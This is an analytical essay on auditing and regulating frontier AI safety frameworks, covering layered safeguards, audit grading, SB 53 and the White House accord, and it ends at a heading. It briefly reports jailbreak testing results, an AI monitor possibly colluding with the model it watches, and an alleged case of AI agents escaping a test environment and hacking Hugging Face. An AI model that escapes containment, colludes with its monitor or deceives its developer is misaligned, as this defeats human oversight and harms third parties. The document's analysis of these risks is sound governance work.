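Stating a risk as a number makes it easier to challenge, which answers much of the objection that nobody can reliably quantify an unknown danger. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000, while some of the agency's engineers said one in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman could show in 1986 that the managers' estimate was absurd because they had stated a number. He would have had less to work with if they had written that the risk was "appropriately low".

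The critics' case is weaker when they say that protections against jailbreaks collapse within "days or minutes" of release and that there is no principled reason to expect change. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about ten hours to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. That is not strong protection, but most would-be misusers can't supply ten hours of expert work, so the safeguards do reduce misuse by amateurs. It is unclear whether they also reduce the worst risks, so the critics are still right to demand an estimate.

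### When do imperfect layers add up?

Most developers would answer that no single measure has to be reliable. A company can train its model to refuse, filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and have staff investigate them. Each layer can fail, but an attacker has to get past all of them. Aviation and nuclear power also rely on layers of safeguards, and they are very safe.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but how far depends on whether the layers fail together. For two layers,

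P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If each of two layers misses 10% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. If the layers have exactly the same blind spots, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds expense but no protection. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. That is well below 10%, so the developers are right that imperfect layers can lower risk, but it is more than five times the rate a company would report if it multiplied the two miss rates.

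Layers of protection in an AI system can fail together for many reasons. A company may build its filter from the same model that the filter protects, or train both on the same examples. Collman and colleagues raise this concern about Google DeepMind's plan to have an AI monitor the written reasoning of its most capable model. The model could outwit a weaker monitor, and a monitor that is a copy of the model might collude with it. A human reviewer can also weaken a layer by skimming the alerts because she trusts the filter.

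Attackers also choose their requests and can tailor them to the safeguards they face. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), mostly at the research group FAR.AI, built a system with filters on both the requests and the answers. Standard attacks succeeded on 0% of a set of seriously harmful requests, but an attack designed against the whole system succeeded on 71%. The 0% figure is correct for the standard attacks, but a company that published it alone would overstate how well the system resists attack.

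A company that claims a second layer adds protection has to test that layer on requests that get past the first. This takes more work than testing each layer separately. If the first layer lets through one request in ten, testers need about 3,000 requests to get the 299 clean trials of the second layer that a 1% limit requires. They should then repeat the test with skilled attackers who know that both layers exist.

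The company also has to show that each layer is switched on. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any calculation that counts the classifier as a working layer during such a gap is wrong, even if somebody carefully measured the classifier's error rate beforehand.

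Arguments can fail together, as filters can. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment running through a model's behavior without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they were independent. But the experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have found misalignment in them, and the tests of the current models presumably use similar methods. A blind spot in those methods would make at least two of the four claims fail at once.

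## How auditors should report a control that cannot be met

A company can pass an audit of its procedures even if it has not defined a standard it must meet. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether staff had written a report on a model's capabilities, and whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had made a decision on it and shared that decision with the board. The same policy required ASL-4 security, meant to protect against theft by states, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but Anthropic had not defined that standard.

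The reviewer could therefore have found every procedure in order without mentioning that Anthropic had not yet described the safeguards. This was not a breach, because Anthropic only had to describe them before it trained or deployed a model that needed them. But it wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and nine months later it announced that a single company might find some of them impossible. A reviewer with a wider brief could have asked in 2025 to see the plan and budget for those safeguards.

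Reviewing procedures was a reasonable place to start, since nobody had reviewed such a policy before and Anthropic separately expected independent experts to test its ASL-3 security. But the procedures left a lot to management. If Anthropic could not install an ASL-3 safeguard immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure that gave "the same level of assurance". Someone reviewing only the procedures could confirm that both had approved the measure, but not that it gave the same level of assurance.

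### How serious is a missing control?

Accountants have a settled way to report gaps like this, using the three grades of severity in AS 2201, the PCAOB standard on internal controls. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Grade | What it means in accounting | Possible AI example | Whom the auditor tells in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in time | Staff skipped two of the year's weekly checks on who can open the weights | Management |
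| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the company's reporting | For six months, nobody checked whether former employees could still log in | The board's audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through | Any engineer can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Management and the audit committee, then the public through an adverse opinion |

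Under AS 2201, a company has a deficiency in design if a control that it needs is missing. An infeasible control already fits this definition, because it is missing until somebody can carry it out. A company has a deficiency in operation if the person in charge of a control lacks the authority to perform it. For example, the head of research might be able to overrule a safety officer who is supposed to halt dangerous training runs, which the company could correct quickly.

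Auditors grade a deficiency by how likely the controls are to let an error through and how large the error could be, so a company doesn't get a better grade just because nobody has stolen its weights yet. Auditors also have to consider deficiencies together. Weekend alerts that nobody reads and a password that four engineers share might each be a minor problem, but together they could let a thief use the password on a Saturday without anyone noticing until Monday.

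A compensating control, which substitutes for one the company can't meet, improves the grade only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. A monthly review of export logs would not make up for a missing approval step, because a thief could have the weights for weeks before anyone looked.

The word "material" is harder to transfer to AI. An accountant can compare an error with the year's profit, but an AI auditor would need the company's risk tolerance, and SaferAI found no company that stated one as a probability and a severity. The PCAOB lets auditors judge likelihood without a number, and also has them consider what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The officials test is probably too lenient for AI, since a developer's officials would bear little of the harm from a stolen model. The auditor should at least write down which harm counted as material,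 for example one that kills thousands of people.

Companies and auditors may also bargain over these grades. Only a material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, so a company has good reason to argue that its worst problem is a significant deficiency instead, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to agree.

### Opinions with exceptions, and no opinion at all

PCAOB's *AS 3105* and IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* both set out three alternatives to a clean opinion on a company's accounts. A qualified opinion states that the accounts are fair except for a particular matter. An adverse opinion states that they are not fair. A disclaimer states that the auditor declines to give an opinion.

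American rules require a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is not "clear or forceful enough". If the auditor could not examine something, the exception has to cover what the auditor might have found there. An AI auditor who followed this rule would write "except for any breaches that the missing March logs might have revealed", which is more alarming and more accurate than "except that we did not see the March logs". If the client seriously restricted what the auditor could examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

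The rules are stricter for internal controls. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion, and an auditor whose work is restricted must either disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

Auditors could give a separate opinion on each risk. A company might get a clean opinion on its weapons filter, an adverse one on theft by states, and a disclaimer on whether its models deceive it. AI companies would no doubt prefer a single qualified opinion, such as "the safeguards are effective, except against theft by states", but that sounds like a pass even if theft by states is the company's largest risk. If auditors instead gave one adverse opinion on the whole company, every developer would get one as long as none can stop a state's top-priority operation, and readers could not tell which companies were careful.

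That disclaimer would depart from accounting practice. Under AS 3105, an auditor who lacks evidence because the company deleted or withheld it should consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. But when the evidence does not exist yet, as when a lawsuit is still before the courts, the auditor can ordinarily give a clean opinion if enough evidence supports management's analysis of the uncertainty.

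A financial auditor can give a clean opinion when a company honestly discloses that it doesn't know how a lawsuit will end, because the court will eventually rule. Nobody knows when, or if, a test will show whether a model is deceiving its developer. Readers could easily mistake a clean opinion on the company's honest disclosure for a clean opinion on the model. An AI auditor should therefore give no opinion on the risk of deception, and should state whether the company withheld the evidence or nobody knows how to produce it.

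### Exceptions for card payments, cloud services and power grids

Some regimes let a company depart from a rule under certain conditions. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, but a business that cannot meet a requirement as written may use a compensating control. According to the terms reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, the business must have a "legitimate and documented" technical or business constraint, and its substitute must match the intent and rigor of the requirement and provide a similar level of defense. The first entry on the form, reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, is the constraint.

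In *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, O'Connor and Bloomfield explain the rules with an invented requirement that staff cycle to work five days a week to limit air pollution. An employee who drives a quad bike instead fails the requirement. A company that provides a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control. An employee who misses a day of cycling because of a puncture, and then buys a repair kit, has had a lapse and fixed it. O'Connor and Bloomfield warn that poor planning justifies neither a compensating control nor leniency about a lapse, and that pleasing customers does not count as a constraint.

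The PCI Security Standards Council treats companies that cannot meet a requirement differently from those that would rather meet it another way. A company that prefers its own method has to satisfy the requirement's stated objective with a control it designs, documents and tests, according to the council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*. A company also cannot use a compensating control to excuse a task it failed to do in the past. Under a rule that made the same distinction, Anthropic would have to say which of its recommendations for the industry it could carry out alone.

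PCI DSS also has a supplement under which companies record the cause of any failure in a critical security control and the date and time it began and ended. An AI company with such records could tell its auditor in which months it had estimated risk as if a filter were on when it was off.

Under FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for American government agencies, a provider lists each known weakness in a "plan of action and milestones", with the planned fix, the person responsible and a deadline. For years the usual limits were 30 days for high-risk flaws, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. Deadlines like these suit flaws that somebody knows how to fix. Nobody can give a realistic completion date for a control that depends on a future scientific discovery, so the plan should instead give the date by which the company will next decide whether to keep accepting the risk.

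Electricity companies in North America can ask for a technical feasibility exception from certain cybersecurity rules. *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016), from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, describes this as an exception from "Strict Compliance". MRO's *Technical Feasibility Exceptions* notes that the appendix also covers changing and ending an exception. The federal energy regulator ordered changes to the exception procedure in January 2010 and again that October, according to Electric Reliability Law Blog's *NERC Issues Notice of Two Proposed Alternative Amendments to NERC Rules* (2010).

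| Exception | What the company has to provide | How a company could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS: compensating control | A documented constraint, and a substitute with a similar level of defense | Describing an inconvenience as a constraint |
| PCI DSS: its own method | A control of its own design, with evidence that it meets the stated objective | Choosing a test that its control is sure to pass |
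| FedRAMP: plan of action | A listed weakness, an owner and a date | Extending the date again and again |
| NERC: technical feasibility exception | A request that shows why strict compliance is not technically feasible | Keeping old equipment because it can't comply |

The card council's staff warn about the first of these abuses, and the others are inferences from how the rules work.

NERC's rules provide for a public annual report with a confidential appendix, which electricity companies have to help prepare. AI auditors could do the same, so that the public learns which controls no developer can meet, but not how to break into a server. A count of exceptions can also reveal a badly written rule. Of the examples of compensating controls that O'Connor and Bloomfield collected from card-security assessors, 123 concerned identifying users and controlling their access, and 29 concerned regular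 security testing. If most AI developers needed an exception from the same clause, somebody should review it.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor can usually tell from documents that a control is absent, but needs more access to find out whether the company is unable or unwilling to provide the control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

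| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through its interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Secret training runs, and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
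| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A company that promised an AAL-4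 audit today would be adding a control to its framework that it could not implement.

An AAL-1 auditor could have noticed by reading alone that ASL-4 was missing. But auditors at this level take the company's statements largely at face value. Judging why it was missing requires AAL-2, because auditors would need to interview security engineers and read the budget requests that managers turned down. An auditor with less access should write only that "the company states that it cannot meet this control."

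A company might also claim that a control is infeasible but refuse to show its reasons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification. The natural inference here is that the company could meet the control but has chosen not to.

Readers need to know what access auditors had when they reached a finding, but published reports seldom include this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some written by developers and some by outsiders. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the company had chosen or paid the evaluators. The scores measure only disclosure, so the evaluations themselves may have been good.

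### Auditors on the company's payroll

A control may stay infeasible for years, while outside auditors change. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how AI companies could set up the kind of audit department that banks and listed companies already have. Internal auditors report to the board and can, in principle, see everything. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists for technical work, because the company can then share its most sensitive information with fewer people.

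The work divides into audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because users keep inventing new jailbreaks. Findings about governance, such as who can halt a release, stay current longest and cost the least to produce.

An internal team could keep the list of controls that the company cannot meet and check that the interim measures are still running. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so there could be three releases between annual audits.

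Brundage and colleagues do not think internal auditors are independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. That seems right, especially when the finding is that the company's most prominent promise is impossible to keep. A sensible approach is the one in AS 2201, where outside auditors may use the work of competent, objective internal auditors but should do more of the testing themselves as the risk rises. Outside auditors should do most of the testing when the missing control is a safeguard against catastrophe.

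### A model finding

The company in this finding is invented, along with its framework and all the evidence.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Clause | "The company shall not train any model that could automate most of its research unless the weights are secure against theft by state agencies." |
| Criterion | The company should be able to put the safeguard in place on the day a model meets the trigger. |
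| Evidence | On 12 October 2026, the company could not rule out that its next model would meet the trigger. In a test that month, outside specialists using a state agency's methods copied a dummy weights file in nine days. The auditor interviewed eleven security engineers and read two rejected budget requests. Level of assurance: AAL-2. |
| Cause | *Technique:* no supplier sells hardware that would let staff run the model without exposing its weights. *Power:* the company cannot check staff against intelligence files. *Cost:* the company could have isolated its training network by September, but managers postponed the work to avoid delaying a product. |
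| Severity | Material weakness. There is a reasonable possibility that a state agency could steal the weights before the company noticed. The auditor knows of no theft, which does not affect the grade. |
| Opinion | Adverse on theft by states. The auditor gives separate opinions on other risks. |
| Interim measure | The company has put the next model's training on hold and moved existing weights to an isolated server. Two people approve each export. The board's risk committee accepted the remaining risk on 20 November. The company complies with the clause while training is on hold, but the security that the clause requires is still missing. |
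| Date for review | The head of security reports on the training network by 31 January 2027. The auditor reviews the finding by 31 March 2027, or at once if the company resumes training or changes the clause. |

The criterion is whether the bound party can carry out the control now, which is one of the seven questions for a working control. The auditor could have written a separate finding for any other question the clause failed.

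The finding lists the causes separately so that the company's managers can't blame an unsolved research problem for the postponed network, which needs only their decision.

The company has to design the interim measure itself. In the card industry, an assessor who helped design a control is not allowed to assess it, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* explains. AI companies will be tempted to ask their auditors for help because few people know how to protect a model from state attackers.

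Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The public version of this finding could leave out how the specialists got in, but it should keep the cause and the grade. Otherwise readers would learn that the company had a security problem but not that its managers had chosen to accept part of it.

Someone also has to close the finding. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4* created an engagement in which an auditor reports only on whether an earlier material weakness still exists. The engagement is voluntary, which would be a flaw here because a company that has not fixed the problem has little reason to order the report. The review date in the finding should therefore bind the company whether or not it has fixed the problem.

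### Does the finding excuse the company?

A skeptic might object that a company wants its auditor to call a control infeasible. Once the auditor has confirmed that nobody could implement the control, the company can show the report to its critics and carry on as before. The card council warns that poor planning is no excuse, probably because some companies have tried to use it as one.

The model finding guards against this because its grade does not depend on the cause of the security gap. Thieves can use a gap whether it comes from laziness or from the limits of science. The finding also leaves the ban on training in force, since reporting that the safeguard is unavailable confirms that the ban applies.

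If a company renews an interim measure every quarter for two years, that measure has become its real standard, and the original clause no longer has any effect. Auditors can show this by stating the number of renewals in the public summary. After two or three renewals, they should report that the company has in effect replaced the clause, and give an opinion on the replacement.

### Does it punish candor?

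Companies may complain that reporting an unmeetable control as a material weakness penalizes honesty. Suppose one developer promises to secure its model weights against states and can't, while a rival promises only "appropriate security". An auditor who checks each company against its own text will report a material weakness at the first developer and give the rival a clean report, even if the rival's weights are easier to steal. The first developer will probably copy its rival's wording the following year.

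This is a strong argument against auditing companies only on their own promises, but it is weaker if auditors start from the risk, as accountants do. Under AS 2201, a missing control is a deficiency if the company needs it to meet a control objective, even if the company never promised it. If the objective is to prevent theft by states, both developers have the same material weakness and get the same adverse opinion.

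The auditor can also credit a developer for disclosing a problem without changing the grade. If management leaves a material weakness out of its own assessment, AS 2201 requires the auditor to note the omission in the report. Under a similar rule, the ambitious developer could show that it had disclosed the problem itself, while its rival would have to explain why an outsider found it first.

This works only if auditors hold every developer to the same objectives. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are not yet any universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Without them, the auditors that six companies are hiring under the White House accord may have to work from each company's own framework, and the company with the vaguest one would find it easiest to pass.

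## How regulators can treat controls that do not work

An auditor who finds a missing control can only report it. The law determines whether the company has to act, and since January 2026 laws have begun to apply to AI safety frameworks. Most of these laws require each company to follow the framework it wrote, so a developer that promised very little can comply easily.

### What California's SB 53 requires

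SB 53 is strictest for large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, for example because a model escaped its developer's control.

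The law requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its mitigations and the security of unreleased model weights. But it sets no standard for what the company writes about each one. For example, "We apply the mitigations that we judge appropriate" arguably describes an approach.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

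Suppose a company's framework promises security against theft by nation-states for any model that can automate AI research, and nobody can provide that security. SB 53 has no effect on the promise until a model has that capability. If the company then trains the model without the promised security, it has failed to comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception doesn't protect the company, because it covers statements and not conduct.

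The easiest way for the company to escape the promise is to change it. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the statute would let a company drop the clause on the day a model met the trigger and explain why a month later. A court might decide that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the statute doesn't settle this. Requiring a justification is still an improvement, because xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear one when they loosened commitments in 2025. Today that would probably be a violation.

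Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists the late changes, which included adding the good-faith exception, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, and narrowing some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, stealing a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under the main part of the law only if someone dies or is injured. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the auditors would have checked each developer against its own protocols.

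### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three states as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to her office, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

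The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to define and justify measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the company chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable, and many of the mitigations only have to be "appropriate".

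Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

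### Is a vague promise safer?

If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can lower its risk by promising less. Suppose a company expects to break a precise promise about once in ten years. At California's maximum, the expected fine is $100,000 a year. A promise to take "appropriate" measures carries no expected fine, because nobody can show that the company broke it.

Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine is too small to deter companies of this size. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in yearly revenue in early 2026, and a company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. But if the fine is too small to deter a breach, it also doesn't explain why a company would water down its framework. Companies probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and having to hand over internal emails.

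If a legislature raised the fine and changed nothing else, companies would probably write vaguer frameworks, because the incentive to be vague would grow with the fine. For the same company, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. A one in ten chance of paying it each year would be an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough for the lawyers who draft the framework to take it into account.

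Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the best-known test of this idea. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published the framework shortly before the law took effect, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply as many people had expected. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations attached to them. On her account, Anthropic is legally bound only by vague promises and not by its detailed ones.

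In December 2025, Anthropic said the new framework would be for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic also said that much of the new framework reflected practices it had followed for years.

These accounts are compatible. If a company wants to keep an ambitious policy and revise it often, it has a good reason to keep that policy away from the Attorney General, which is the incentive the critics describe. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

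Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 had given it little reason to be cautious there, so competition explains the change better than the law does. Companies also published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. The laws seem to have made companies write more without adding commitments, although this evidence covers only a handful of companies over one year.

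The voluntary policy may carry more legal risk than either side assumes. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that a filter was running when it knew the filter wasn't, the Attorney General could presumably sue, though a promise about the future would be harder to challenge.

### California's case against OpenAI

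On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Three kinds of protection were allegedly missing or inadequate:

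- OpenAI ran models that it knew to be dangerous in a test environment with exploitable flaws.
- It left out or removed, during training and experiments, safeguards that it builds into its public models.
- Its monitoring failed. For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

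The second allegation is weaker than the others, because a developer that wants to know what a model can do has good reason to switch off its refusals for the test, and outside testers do the same. Switching them off makes containment and monitoring, the subjects of the other two allegations, more important. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack.

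No court has ruled on any of this, and the complaint presents only the state's side. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Before the state sued, OpenAI had paused some training and begun monitoring its strongest models more closely. These steps help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they don't address the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading.

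The state is suing under two laws that are much older than frontier AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials seek to end a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community at large, such as a factory's pollution of a river.

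A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised, so a vague framework offers little protection against it. OpenAI's promises still matter because the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A company that had said nothing would face only part of this complaint. The state had to wait for an attack before it could describe the harm, but a breach of a framework could give it a reason to act earlier.

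### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on monitoring, internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting by then where independent board members review its compliance.

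Anyone could check most of these commitments, but a company could keep them without becoming safer. It can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and the audit has no deadline. The company also writes the minimum standards itself.

The companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about the commitments they made from 2023. The average score was just over half, but the average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment. A zero means a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, but its weights may still have been well protected.

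Auditors have criticized the accord too. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm points out that the accord doesn't define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it helped design, and still issue a favorable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors and warns that careless firms could undercut careful ones.

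Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman sells the accredited assessments that Desai recommends, as her article discloses, and accreditation tends to keep out new competitors, which might include small research groups that know how to test frontier models. Her main point is still correct, and other professions settled it long ago. California has begun to do the same for AI with AB 1405, signed in September, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

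### Five responses and two developers

Regulators could respond to weak controls in at least five ways. The table applies each to the two developers from the discussion of audits. One promises to secure its weights against theft by states but can't, and its rival promises only "appropriate security".

| Response | The ambitious developer | The vague rival |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the text, and read ambiguity against its author | Breaks the law if it trains the model anyway | Probably has nothing to fear |
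| Set minimum content | Can keep its promise or write one it can meet | Has to name an attacker and a test |
| Require labels for goals and explanations of gaps | Lists the promise as a goal and explains what protects the weights now | Has to explain what protects the weights now |
| Have outside bodies write the standards | Has to meet the common standard | Has to meet the same standard |
| Treat overclaims as deception | Is liable if it claims that states can't steal the weights | Is liable if it knows that its security is poor |

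### Reading unclear clauses against the company

Courts have long interpreted unclear contracts, especially insurance policies, against the party that wrote them, because the customer had no part in the drafting. A regulator could likewise interpret unclear clauses in a safety framework against the company. The company writes the framework alone, knows what it meant, and can easily clarify a clause before having to apply it to a model. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have relied on an "ambiguous" clause to release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards.

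California might not need a new law. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and the Attorney General could argue that this favors the stricter reading of a framework. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are often reluctant to impose a penalty when the defendant had no clear notice of its duty.

The rule also works only on clauses with two or more definite meanings. OpenAI's clause could be read as either covering or not covering a model without long-range autonomy, so a court could choose the stricter reading. "Appropriate safeguards" has no stricter reading to choose. Companies would learn this quickly, and some would replace their ambiguous clauses with ones that have no definite meaning. The rule is worth having only if something else prevents that.

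### Can a law set minimum content without going out of date?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of SB 53. Gallagher reports Ball's view that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead. Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right place to start when prescriptive rules can't keep up.

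Opponents of fixed rules have good evidence. The draft of the EU's AI Act required datasets "free of errors", which nobody could provide. If a legislature had written a biology test into law in 2024, most new models would now pass it, and companies would still be paying to run it. Fixed rules can also take up the time of the few engineers who know how to build something better.

But this argument is mostly about values, such as which test to use and what score is too high. A law can require a company to state a value without choosing it. A clause might read:

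> For each threshold, the framework shall name the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, the safeguard that then applies, and the person responsible for it.

This rule does not depend on the state of AI in a particular year. SaferAI found hardly any measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, so even a rule this modest would change most frameworks.

The weakness is that companies would choose convenient numbers. xAI's limit of 50% on lying, for example, would satisfy the clause. Requiring companies to explain how the number relates to the risk would help. A company could still give a poor explanation, but outsiders could at least argue about the number.

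*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The report supports the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Policymakers would learn from that evidence before writing stricter rules. Ball advised on the report before he joined OpenAI, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic.

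The bargain is a reason for frameworks to be more detailed. Officials can't verify that a company applied "appropriate" mitigations, and they would learn little by trying. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, frameworks need to contain claims that could turn out to be wrong.

In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law, and a shutdown order to the developer wouldn't stop copies of an open model that other people run.

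### Separating goals from promises

Britain lets listed companies depart from its corporate governance code if they explain why, an approach known as "comply or explain". A regulator could apply it to safety frameworks by making each company sort its controls under three headings:

| Heading | What the company has to add |
|---|---|
| Working now | Evidence that the control is running |
| Ready when a trigger is met | Proof of a trial, and the time needed to switch the control on |
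| Goal | What is missing, who is working on it, and what protects people in the meantime |

This would remove much of the penalty for candor. A developer could say it hopes to stop state-backed thieves without risking a fine if it fails, and readers would know not to rely on that hope. Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under SB 53, a company that listed an untested control as "working now" could also face a claim for making a false statement.

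A company could abuse the system by calling everything a goal. Britain's experience is discouraging, because its Financial Reporting Council has repeatedly criticized companies for thin explanations. The regulator would therefore need a short list of controls that no company may treat as a goal, such as logging who has access to the weights, recording dangerous-capability tests, and reporting incidents. Every leading developer can do all of this today. For harder controls, the regulator could borrow the conditions that other industries attach to exceptions, including a review date.

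### Who else could write the standards?

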